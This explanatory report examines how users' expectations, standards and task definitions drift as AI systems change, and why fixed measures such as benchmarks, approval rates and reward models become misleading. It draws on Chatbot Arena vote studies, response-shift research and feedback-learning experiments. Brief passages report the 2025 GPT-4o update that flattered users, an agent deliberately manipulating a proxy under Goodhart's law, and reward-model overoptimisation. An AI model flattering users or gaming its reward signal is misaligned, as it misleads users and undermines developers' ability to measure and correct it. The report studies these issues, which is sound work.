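# Changing user expectations and task definitions as an AI system learns and changes over time

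## What a fixed measure assumes about the people it stands for

People's expectations of an AI system, and the tasks they give it, change as they use it, and often the system changes over the same months. A learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes during use, whether through further training, through stored memory of a user, or because the developer replaces it with a new version. For example, *real time rl for composer*, a March 2026 post by the code editor company Cursor, describes how its engineers turn users' interactions with the coding model Composer into a training signal and produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) every five hours.

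Developers and buyers want to know whether such a system is useful. Because usefulness is hard to observe, they record something easier, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. This stand-in is called a proxy measure. It is a static proxy if someone fixed its questions, labels or weights at one time and others reuse them later unchanged. Static proxies are cheap, and anyone can compare a score from June with one from January. But the comparison is sound only if the people the measure represents still judge as they did when it was made, and no one can confirm that from the score alone.

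### What the common measures hold fixed

Benchmarks are the most rigid kind of fixed measure. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists what most AI benchmarks keep constant: the items, the scoring rules, the isolation of each trial, and the criteria for success. Keeping these constant makes results reproducible, but it leaves out whatever builds up over a long collaboration, such as trust or the meaning of earlier remarks. It also replaces the user's view of a correct answer with the benchmark author's.

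Even though people give new ratings all the time, an analyst who pools ratings from different months assumes that the raters' standards stayed the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a paper on ratings of AI-generated ideas, advises researchers to treat human criteria as a changing variable and to report whether the same people give an item the same rating twice.

A reward model is software trained on people's past comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the AI system to score well on those predictions. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning comes from settings where rewards are stable, while human preferences keep changing with experience. It adds that a reward model at best compresses many qualities into one number. The balance between those qualities,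 such as accuracy and friendliness, therefore stays as the original raters set it.

Satisfaction and engagement rates come from current users, so they do not age as a benchmark does. But the interpretation of each response stays fixed, so a thumbs-up in June counts as much as one in January. Product teams also tend to collect these rates in short experiments. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by data scientists from Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere, gives the example of a two-week test of a coding agent. The test might cover routine debugging, whereas users turn to the agent for code migrations after the launch. Some users also get better at prompting, while others have a bad first experience and do not return, even after the model improves.

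### Five causes of a changed score

Imagine a product whose users mark every answer as good or not good. The score is the share of requests for which the quality of the answer, weighed by that user's criteria, reaches that user's standard. In symbols:

S = Σ p(u) · m(x | u) · G(u, x), summed over all users u and tasks x,

where G(u, x) = 1 if w(u) · q(x) ≥ r(u), and 0 otherwise.

- q(x) is the quality of the system's answer to task x, as a list of scores for accuracy, tone, length and so on. It changes when the system changes.
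- r(u) is the user's standard: how good an answer must be before user u calls it good.
- w(u) stands for the user's criteria, that is, the weight user u gives to each quality.
- m(x | u) is the task mix, the share of user u's requests that are of kind x.
- p(u) is the share of all requests that comes from user u, so it changes when people join, leave or use the product more.

A task x includes the user's task definition, meaning what the user intends the system to accomplish and what counts as finished, so the same typed words can be a different task later. An expectation is what a user believes the system will do. It has no symbol of its own and mainly affects r(u), since a person who has come to expect more will often require more before calling an answer good.

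An analyst who records S once a month has one equation and five unknowns. Suppose users of a writing assistant mark 80% of its answers good in January and 80% again in June. The obvious explanation is that neither the assistant nor its users changed. For example, if quality runs from 0 to 100, the January answers are spread evenly between 40 and 90, and users accept anything from 50 upwards, then four in five answers pass in January. The same share will pass in June if nothing changes.

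Now suppose the developer improved the assistant so that every answer gained ten points, and users got used to the better drafts and raised their bar to 60. The June answers are spread between 50 and 100, four in five again pass, and the monthly report shows the same flat line. But the team's half year of work, which achieved nothing in the first case, has now kept users from becoming dissatisfied.

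Other combinations lead to 80% as well. The figures in this table are invented, but each row adds up.

| What happened | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| The system improved and users brought harder tasks | 90% of emails and 40% of reports are good; emails are 80% of requests | 95% of emails and 65% of reports are good; emails are 50% of requests |
| The system got worse and demanding users left | Easy-going users approve 90%, demanding users 65%; easy-going users send 60% of requests | Easy-going users approve 85%, demanding users 60%; easy-going users send 80% of requests |
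| Users changed their criteria and the system stayed the same | Users approve the 80% of answers that read well | Users approve the 80% of answers that have their facts right |

On their own, the departures in the middle row would have raised the score to 85%. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who or what is being averaged, and here it cancels a real decline. In the bottom row, if good style and correct facts occur independently, 16% of answers go from good to bad and another 16% from bad to good, so nearly a third of the verdicts reverse but the total does not change.

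Such flat lines occur in practice. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. They treat the change in an average score as the sum of the change in the agent, the change in who rates it, and noise. The raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is almost no change. But one reviewer had worked alone until late May, when a second joined who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. After adjusting for the reviewers' severity, the agent improved by 0.102 standard deviations a month. Between early May and early August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13.

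The correction estimates the effect of who was judging. It works only because the two reviewers scored the same batches, and it assumes that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both had become stricter or more lenient together, the result would look exactly like a change in the agent. The people and jobs in the interviews also changed, with software roles rising from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May.

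The assumption that people's standards stay fixed looks doubtful for the general public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters called both answers bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the models had improved greatly in between. An operator who wants to distinguish changes in the system from changes in people's standards needs more than the score, for instance anchor items, which are unchanged outputs that people judge again later.

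### Goodhart's law and data drift

People who distrust metrics usually cite Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who in 1975 described how monetary indicators became unreliable after central banks made them targets. The popular wording dates from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

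*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal form, selecting hard on the proxy leads to unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but learning to write longer answers does not by itself make a system's answers better. In the adversarial form, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimising may be useless or harmful, depending on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy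 between measure and goal. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long.

All of this requires somebody to optimise for the measure, but a stale measure can fail even when nobody does. Suppose that nobody trains the writing assistant on its approval rate and that no manager's bonus depends on it. If users raised their standards in the spring, an 80% approval rate in June still means something different from 80% in January. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) makes the same point about safety evidence. A claim made at release can go out of date because of accumulated memory, altered tools or a new workload, even though the system never fails a release-time test. Optimising less hard, the usual precaution against Goodhart's law, therefore doesn't help when a measure has gone out of date.

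The two faults can also occur together. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals in training, and that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Goodhart's law applies to the overreliance on short-term feedback. Neglecting how use evolves is a separate mistake, which a developer could make even with a signal that played no part in training.

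Engineers also use the term "data drift" for measures that go out of date. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) gives the standard notation, with X for the inputs and y for the right answer. In data drift, also called virtual drift, P(X) changes but P(y | X) does not, so different cases arrive but each case keeps its right answer. In real drift, P(y | X) changes, so the same case now has a different right answer. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of someone who reads the news. The drift is virtual if the mix of articles changes but the reader's interests stay the same, and real if the reader's interests change.

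In the formula above, data drift is a change in the task mix. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift toward cases that used to be rare from drift into cases nobody had seen before. Given suitable assumptions, an analyst can correct an old test for the first kind by reweighting it. If debugging was 10% of the test and is now 40% of use, the analyst can count the debugging results more heavily. But as Chou and colleagues note, reweighting can't recover results for a kind of task the test never contained, however much data it collected.

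Changes in standards and criteria resemble real drift, since an answer that was good in January may no longer be a good answer to the same request in June. Research on data streams has produced detectors for this kind of drift, many of which work by detecting a rise in the error rate. But according to Cossu and colleagues, the usual set-up supplies the true label soon after each prediction. A static proxy has only its old labels, so if a system keeps agreeing with them, its measured error rate doesn't rise and this type of detector misses the change.

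### Response shift

Health researchers, who ask patients to rate their own condition before and after treatment, have studied a similar problem for decades under the name "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work on organisational change in 1976 and the term to a 1979 education study by G. S. Howard and colleagues. The study examined an intervention meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the intervention as beneficial. Howard argued that it had changed what they counted as dogmatic. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* describes the assumption that had failed: researchers who use self-reports assume that each person has an internal standard that stays the same from one test to the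 next.

Since 1999, researchers have divided response shift into three parts, and Vanier and colleagues give an example of each. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. A patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Reprioritisation is a change in what matters most to the person, as when someone with lasting injuries from a car crash comes to value relationships above physical functioning. Reconceptualisation is a change in how the person defines the concept being rated. After a depressive disorder, someone who used to think of exhaustion as physical may count it as part of mental health.

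For users of an AI system, recalibration corresponds to a change in standards, r(u), reprioritisation to a change in criteria, w(u), and reconceptualisation to a change in the task definition. For example, a user who once considered a report finished when it read well may now consider it finished only when somebody has checked the sources. Reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are hard to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, found that they commonly occurred together.

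Vanier and colleagues formally define response shift as an effect that occurs whenever the observed change is "not fully explained" by change in what one meant to measure. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Some response shift appeared in 130 of them, but in only 793 of the 4,868 separate effects tested, or 16.3%. Typical recalibration effects were small, between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and typical effects of the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. Even these sizes may be overestimates, because they could be calculated for only 1,130 effects, and response shift was detected about three times as often in that group as overall. Because a serious illness is more disruptive than a new chatbot, these studies of patients are better evidence that people's standards can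 change than of how much they change among users of AI systems.

### Co-adaptation in interactive machine learning

In machine learning, researchers who build systems that learn from a user during a session encountered the problem early. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes students who trained a program called Wekinator to turn gestures into sounds. The students learned to give the program clearer examples, and some adjusted their goals to fit what it could do. A professional cellist trying to train a gesture recogniser learned from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. The paper concludes that one cannot separate the user's and the system's contributions to the result.

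The mutual adjustment of user and system is called co-adaptation, and evaluators were slow to account for it. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed papers published between 2012 and 2017 on 19 systems. They chose visualisation and human-computer interaction venues because they expected authors there to look beyond the algorithm. Yet most of the evaluations covered a single aspect, such as the robustness of the algorithm or the utility of the interface, and only a few paid close attention to how well person and machine worked together. Ten papers included user studies and two were observational. The sample is small and was not meant to be exhaustive.

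Their own system, EvoGraphDice, shows what such evaluations can miss. It proposes views of a dataset, users score each view from one to five, and the program evolves new views from the scores. Experts who brought their own data used the system to reformulate their research questions and form new hypotheses. Testing whether they had answered their original questions would have missed this change. Boukhelifa and colleagues suspected that some measures of this process would emerge only from observing people over a long period. In August 2026, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Long-term Measurements*, were still urging language-model researchers to move from static, short-term evaluation to this kind of long-term measurement.

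## Why the same answer is judged differently later

People judge an answer against a reference point, which is the level of quality they treat as normal. It may be based on what they expected, what they have become used to, or what the system normally does. When a person's reference point rises, their standard r(u) usually rises too, so the same answer can pass in January and fail in June. Psychologists and marketing researchers proposed theories of reference points decades before today's AI assistants, and these theories make different predictions about how people will rate a system that never changes.

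### Where reference points come from

In expectation-confirmation theory, the reference point is what the user expects of the product itself. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on what the consumer expected and on how far the product's performance departed from that expectation, which he called disconfirmation. In his model, satisfaction then influences the consumer's attitude and intention to buy. A two-stage field study of a flu inoculation supported the model, both for people who had the injection and for those who did not.

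According to *expectation confirmation theory*, a Newcastle University review, bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones do, and people may rely more on their initial expectations than on a technology's performance when it is too complex to evaluate easily. A product with a strong reputation can therefore get good ratings for a while regardless of how it performs.

This theory implies that if a system never changes, its ratings should settle. Users who expected too much are disappointed at first, and users who expected little are pleasantly surprised, but both reactions fade as experience brings their expectations closer to the system's actual performance. Under this theory, ratings would keep falling year after year only if users' expectations came from somewhere other than the product.

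Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964) allows for exactly that. The reference point, or adaptation level A, is the average of everything of the same kind that a person has experienced, and a judgement J is proportional to the distance from it:

J = k · (q − A)

Here q is the quality of what is being judged and k is a positive constant. Suppose an assistant has a quality of 70 and a user's experience of AI so far averages 60, so the assistant is ten points above normal. A year later the user has tried several better products, the average has risen to 75, and the same assistant is five points below normal. The theory also predicts that people who first try the assistant after using better systems will judge it harshly from the start. Chen and colleagues note that research on why people continue to use software has measured their expectations of the product itself, but has rarely tested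 whether progress by other products affects those expectations.

In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea of adaptation to happiness. Their "hedonic treadmill" theory claims that people react to good and bad events but soon return to neutral. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, compare this to the way the nose adapts to a smell. If product ratings worked like this, they would depend on how fast quality changes and hardly at all on how high it is. Suppose a developer adds two points of quality a month and users compare each answer with the quality they were getting five months earlier. The answers are always ten points better than that reference point, so ratings stay flat however good the product becomes. If the developer stops improving it, the reference point catches up within five months and ratings drop to neutral.

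The evidence on happiness supports a weaker version of the hedonic treadmill. Diener and colleagues report that Germans who married got, on average, a boost in life satisfaction that soon faded. But widows and widowers recovered over about eight years, and not completely, while people certified as fully disabled stayed 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, with very little adaptation. Individuals also differed in how much they adapted, and different parts of well-being, such as pleasant emotions and life satisfaction, sometimes moved in opposite directions. These numbers do not carry over to AI, because software matters much less to people than losing a spouse. But the findings make it risky to assume that users adapt fully, or that ratings of charm and usefulness will change together.

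### Votes on models that did not change

To compare these predictions, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged systems for a long time without knowing which system they are judging. Chatbot Arena happened to produce such data. Visitors compare two answers to their prompt, then choose a winner, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting.

Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. Some were dated versions that vendors say do not change, such as gpt-4-0314. Others had public, fixed weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The researchers excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models at different times, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

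They assume that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of the voter's threshold:

both bad if max(q_a, q_b) < r

They then compared each pair of models only with the same pair at other dates, so the arrival of stronger models on the site could not hide a change in how people judged the older ones.

For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

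Relative judgements were much steadier. When voters chose one answer, they chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and in 2024 the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows for a change of at most about two points in either direction over those seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less stable in the first months of the data, when there were few votes and a small set of early models. It fell as far as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level and levelled off only in December.

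If voters' standards rose, the ranking should stay the same, because a person can pick the better of two visible answers without remembering any standard. The steady ranking is also evidence against voters having grown careless, since careless voters would have picked the stronger model less often. But the ranking would also stay the same if the prompts became harder for both models equally, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the people or the prompts changed.

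Across the whole site, models seemed to improve without voters becoming more satisfied. A model picked at random from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the start, as the previous section mentioned.

### Harder prompts, hidden changes, a new interface or new voters

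Chen and colleagues re-estimated the monthly rise under many conditions, each intended to remove a rival explanation. If harder prompts were responsible, for instance, the rise should disappear among easy prompts. These are the main results, in percentage points a month:

| Votes included, or adjustment made | Monthly rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
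| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with public weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the web page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the web page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
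| The same voter identifier over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| The same identifier on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First votes only, by date of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

**Harder prompts.** LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025, reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. It also reports a drop in prompts about following instructions, but this came largely from a switch to a different model for sorting prompts into categories. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single language model to label all their prompts, from both 2023 and 2024, by the same written criteria.

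Adjusting for those labels barely reduced the rise, but the public log contains no prompt text, so the labels may miss some kinds of difficulty. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If the unrecorded features pushed the result in the same direction and equally strongly, they would cancel the whole trend only if a complete description of the prompts could explain about 23% of the variation. At 10%, a rise of 0.98 points a month would remain. Nobody knows the true figure, so harder prompts could account for part of the rise.

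Complaints that a model has got worse are sometimes caused by a real fault, and a vendor can change the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length without changing the model version. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues measured answer length over time for 40 models. It stayed stable for eight of them, and the rise appeared among those as well. This check would miss a change that damaged quality without affecting length.

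The similarity of the models' trends is a stronger argument, because separate hidden changes at many companies would be unlikely to produce such similar trends. Of eighteen models with many votes, seventeen had a significant rise in rejections, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. When the monthly change was estimated from pairs that did not involve a given model and subtracted from that model's results, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

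**A new interface.** The site's developers changed the voting page 56 times in this period, and eleven of those changes were major. Rejections rose between the changes, and the jumps at the major ones were no bigger on average than jumps on arbitrary dates. Interfaces can affect votes. When LMArena introduced a page in 2025 that let people continue a conversation and vote again, counting the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. But that redesign came after the period Chen and colleagues studied.

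The data has one anomaly, in its final week. On 7 August 2024, traffic suddenly increased and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by 8.7 points. Without that week, the share rises by 1.56 points a month.

Verdicts became harsher even within the same voter identifier, so a shift from early enthusiasts to later sceptics (a composition effect) would not explain the whole rise. The later people arrived, the more likely they were to reject both answers on their first recorded vote. This fits adaptation-level theory, since newcomers could have used better AI systems elsewhere first. It fits less well with a theory in which people learn only from using this product.

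The identifiers come from network addresses, however, so one identifier may cover several people in a household or an office. People who arrived later may also have differed from those who arrived earlier. Comparisons within an identifier reduce the second problem but not the first.

### What the voting data leave open

Even if the voters changed, their votes cannot show whether they now demand more or have learned to notice flaws that were always there. Chen and colleagues call both becoming pickier. The difference matters to a developer because learning to spot invented facts makes a user's judgments more accurate, while merely getting used to better writing does not.

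The cause is also uncertain. The log does not record which other AI systems people used, and the average strength of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time, so anything else that grew steadily in those months would fit the data equally well. Because the site chooses the models, the researchers could test one short-term version of the adaptation theory. They found that meeting a strong model in one comparison did not make a person harsher in the next. If better AI raises people's reference points, it seems to do so gradually.

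The monthly rise is also more reliable than the total. The typical vote was on a pair of models that people judged for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs judged for at least six months, mostly older open models, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The study's largest figure, a rise of 17.8 points for the same pairs by August 2024, includes the anomalous final week. Some voters judged the same pair of models twice, but with different prompts. To rule out harder prompts completely as the cause, researchers would need people to rate the same saved answer twice.

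More recent data suggest that users' expectations don't always rise as fast as models improve. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of the Arena team, counted "both are bad" votes in comparisons between the top 25 models. The share was roughly 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and to about 9% in the latest period. Results improved a great deal in mathematics, but less in medicine, finance and law.

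Gostev did not hold the models or the prompts fixed, and warns that people's prompts and expectations have changed. Standards may have kept rising while the models improved faster, so these figures do not contradict Chen and colleagues. But if standards always caught up with the models, no improvement would lower the rejection rate for long, and here it roughly halved.

### Ratings over days and weeks of use

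Arena voters compare many models, whereas most people use one or two assistants repeatedly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of repeated use with 2,028 adults in the UK. Each participant was assigned one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and talked to the same version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made these versions by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user.

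At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. People who were charmed at first and people who were unimpressed both got used to the version they had, which is the pattern that expectation-confirmation theory predicts for an unchanged product.

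Ratings of helpfulness followed a different pattern. Participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout the month, but the topic had a larger effect. The researchers had randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss UK policy. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to policy conversations, faster than ratings of their appeal did. The study therefore found stability only in the difference between warm and cold models, not in judgements of usefulness generally.

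Even as the AI's appeal declined, participants' weekly reports showed increasing sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew in all groups, most steeply with the warm versions. For 23% of participants, it rose while their liking for the AI fell. An operator who took falling appeal ratings as a sign that users were about to leave could therefore be badly wrong. Testing for only a day would also lead an operator to overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model a month later.

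Ratings rose in another trial, *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026). Over five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a control group's received no personal information. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness both rose by 0.14 points with each session, and the rise was about the same in all three groups.

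The control group's chatbot remembered nothing from one day to the next, so its rising score reflects a change in the users or in how they used it. A company that tested only the version with memory would probably have attributed the increase to memory.

Ratings of how appropriate the answers were stayed flat, so participants did not simply become more generous either. But about one in ten people dropped out, and the researchers analysed only those who finished, so the averages may overrepresent people who liked the chatbot.

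Ratings may have fallen in some of these studies and risen in others partly because people's first impressions differed. The cold versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made a poor first impression, then did better as people got used to them. The same may be true of a chatbot that gives relationship advice to people who doubt that it can. The direction may also depend on what people were rating. They notice charm in the first minute, so it can only wear off, but they may need several conversations to find out whether advice is useful.

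Users also judge an assistant against the others they have seen. Both trials were too short for AI in general to improve much, but it improved greatly over the fifteen months of Arena votes. Users' opinion of an assistant could easily rise in the first week, as they learn what it is good for, and fall over the following year, as they see better ones.

These explanations do not fully explain why helpfulness lost ground in the UK trial's emotional conversations while usefulness rose for relationship advice in the Google DeepMind trial, even though the tasks are similar. The trials differed in length, model and the comparison they made, and only a longer trial that varied these separately could show which difference was responsible.

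### Feedback that depends on what the learner usually does

When people train a system themselves, they may judge each action against the system's own recent behaviour, as well as against their expectations or other systems. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. A policy is the learner's current probability of taking each action in each situation. Feedback is policy-dependent if it depends on that policy as well as on the action.

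In the experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

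The researchers had programmed every dog's moves, so none of them learned anything. Each dog walked the course twice in its usual way (bad, alright or good) and then took the alright route on the third round, so the first step of that round was identical for all workers. Workers rewarded or punished that step depending on what the dog had done before. Those who had watched a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those with an alright dog gave −18.3, and those with a good dog gave −10.8.

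MacGlashan and colleagues interpret this kind of feedback as an advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

- Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then goes back to its usual behaviour.
- V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start, so it is the average of Q over the learner's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one.
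- A(s, a) is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what the learner usually does.

The advantage doesn't quite explain the result for the alright dog. An alright dog taking the alright route is doing what it always does, so the advantage is zero, but workers gave it clearly negative feedback. Perhaps they expected progress after two rounds of training and punished the lack of it. The advantage correctly predicts the sign of the feedback for the other two dogs, and it describes the feedback better than a fixed score for each action does. It is still an approximation, and the evidence comes from one simple task in which the workers had been told how good the dog was.

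The researchers designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), that learns from feedback of this kind. Its update rule is:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the learner's behaviour. One update goes as follows.

1. In situation s, the learner takes action a, which it does with probability π(s, a).
2. The trainer responds with feedback f, which can be positive, negative or zero.
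3. The algorithm computes ∇π(s, a), the direction in which to change θ so that the action becomes more likely.
4. It divides this by π(s, a). The learner takes common actions more often and so gets more feedback on them, and the division compensates for that.
5. It multiplies the result by the feedback and by a small step size α, and adds it to θ. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves everything as it was.

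If f equals Q on average, a known theorem guarantees that these updates improve the learner's expected reward on average. Subtracting V from Q doesn't change this, because V is the same for every action in a given situation and the action probabilities always add up to 1, so V's effects on the different actions cancel out. Feedback that equals the advantage therefore leads the learner to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. However, the trainer has to estimate the learner's usual behaviour by watching it.

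Suppose a research assistant can answer with or without links to its sources. An answer with links is worth 10 to the user, and one without links is worth 0. The user gives feedback equal to the advantage.

| Share of answers with links | Average value | Feedback on an answer with links | Feedback on an answer without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | +9 | −1 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −9 |
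| 100% | 10 | 0 | −10, if one occurred |

The user praises links strongly when they are rare and says nothing about them once they are normal, although they are worth 10 throughout. COACH handles this well. Suppose a number θ controls the probability π of adding links through the standard logistic curve, π = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), and the step size is 0.1. For an answer with links, ∇π/π is then 1 − π. When the assistant adds links 10% of the time, praise of 9 changes θ by 0.1 × 9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the probability to about 20%. At 90%, praise of 1 changes θ by only 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability hardly moves. At 100%, the user's silence changes nothing, so the assistant keeps adding links.

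Suppose a developer stores this feedback and trains a reward model to predict it, treating each number as the lasting value of that kind of answer. The data contain ten answers with links from the early period, at +9 each, and ninety from the late period, at +1 each, for an average of 1.8. Early on, the assistant also sometimes named a source without linking to it. Such an answer is worth 4, and because the average was then about 1, the user gave it +3. The reward model therefore scores a named source at 3 and a link at 1.8, although the user values the link at 10 and the named source at 4. Training the assistant on these scores would teach it to stop giving links.

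The ranking does not always reverse. If the assistant had still been naming sources without links in the late period, the user would have rated those answers −5, and enough of those ratings would have corrected the ranking. But a learning system tends to stop giving mediocre answers as it improves, so those answers get their feedback early, when the user expects less, while its good answers get most of theirs late.

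MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure in a real robot trained with TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as an example of the reward for an action. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove forward. A single reward was less than the earlier rapid series, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until driving forward looked better. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

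The researchers also used COACH to train a robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER worked for three of them. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how both methods worked, so the result shows that COACH is feasible but is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by asking people to compare two answers at the same moment. Both answers then face the same reference point, and it drops out of the difference:

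(Q(s, a) − V(s)) − (Q(s, b) − V(s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

In the example, a user who saw a link and a named source side by side would prefer the link by 6 points in either period. The Arena votes fit this reasoning, since in 2024 verdicts on whether an answer was acceptable drifted while choices between answers did not. Thumbs-up ratings and other labels given to one answer at a time are not protected from this drift. Comparisons can still become outdated if the user's priorities change. If the user comes to care more about brevity than about sources, Q itself changes, and an old preference for the answer with links may no longer hold.

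## How people's criteria change while they judge

A user who comes to care more about brevity than about sources has changed criteria. This is different from a change of standard, and both are different from random inconsistency. Consider a manager who scores meeting summaries out of 10 for accuracy and for style, weights the two equally, and accepts any summary that averages at least 6. Summary A gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for style, while summary B gets 5 for accuracy and 9 for style. Both average 7, so the manager accepts both. Any of three things might then happen:

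- The manager gets used to better summaries and now requires an average of 8. Both summaries fail. This is a change of standard.
- An invented figure embarrasses the manager in front of a client, and from then on accuracy gets 90% of the weight. Summary A now scores 8.6 and summary B scores 5.4, so only B fails, although the pass mark is still 6. This is a change of criteria.
- On a busy afternoon the manager skims summary A, mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one and rejects the summary. The next morning the manager reads it again and accepts it. This is random inconsistency.

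When people judge the same answers twice, a higher standard only turns acceptances into rejections. A change of criteria can reverse verdicts in either direction, depending on each answer's qualities. Random inconsistency can also reverse them in either direction, but those reversals don't depend on the answers' qualities, and a third round of judging would produce different ones. Researchers rarely ask for a third round, so they usually have only two sets of verdicts to distinguish lasting change from random inconsistency.

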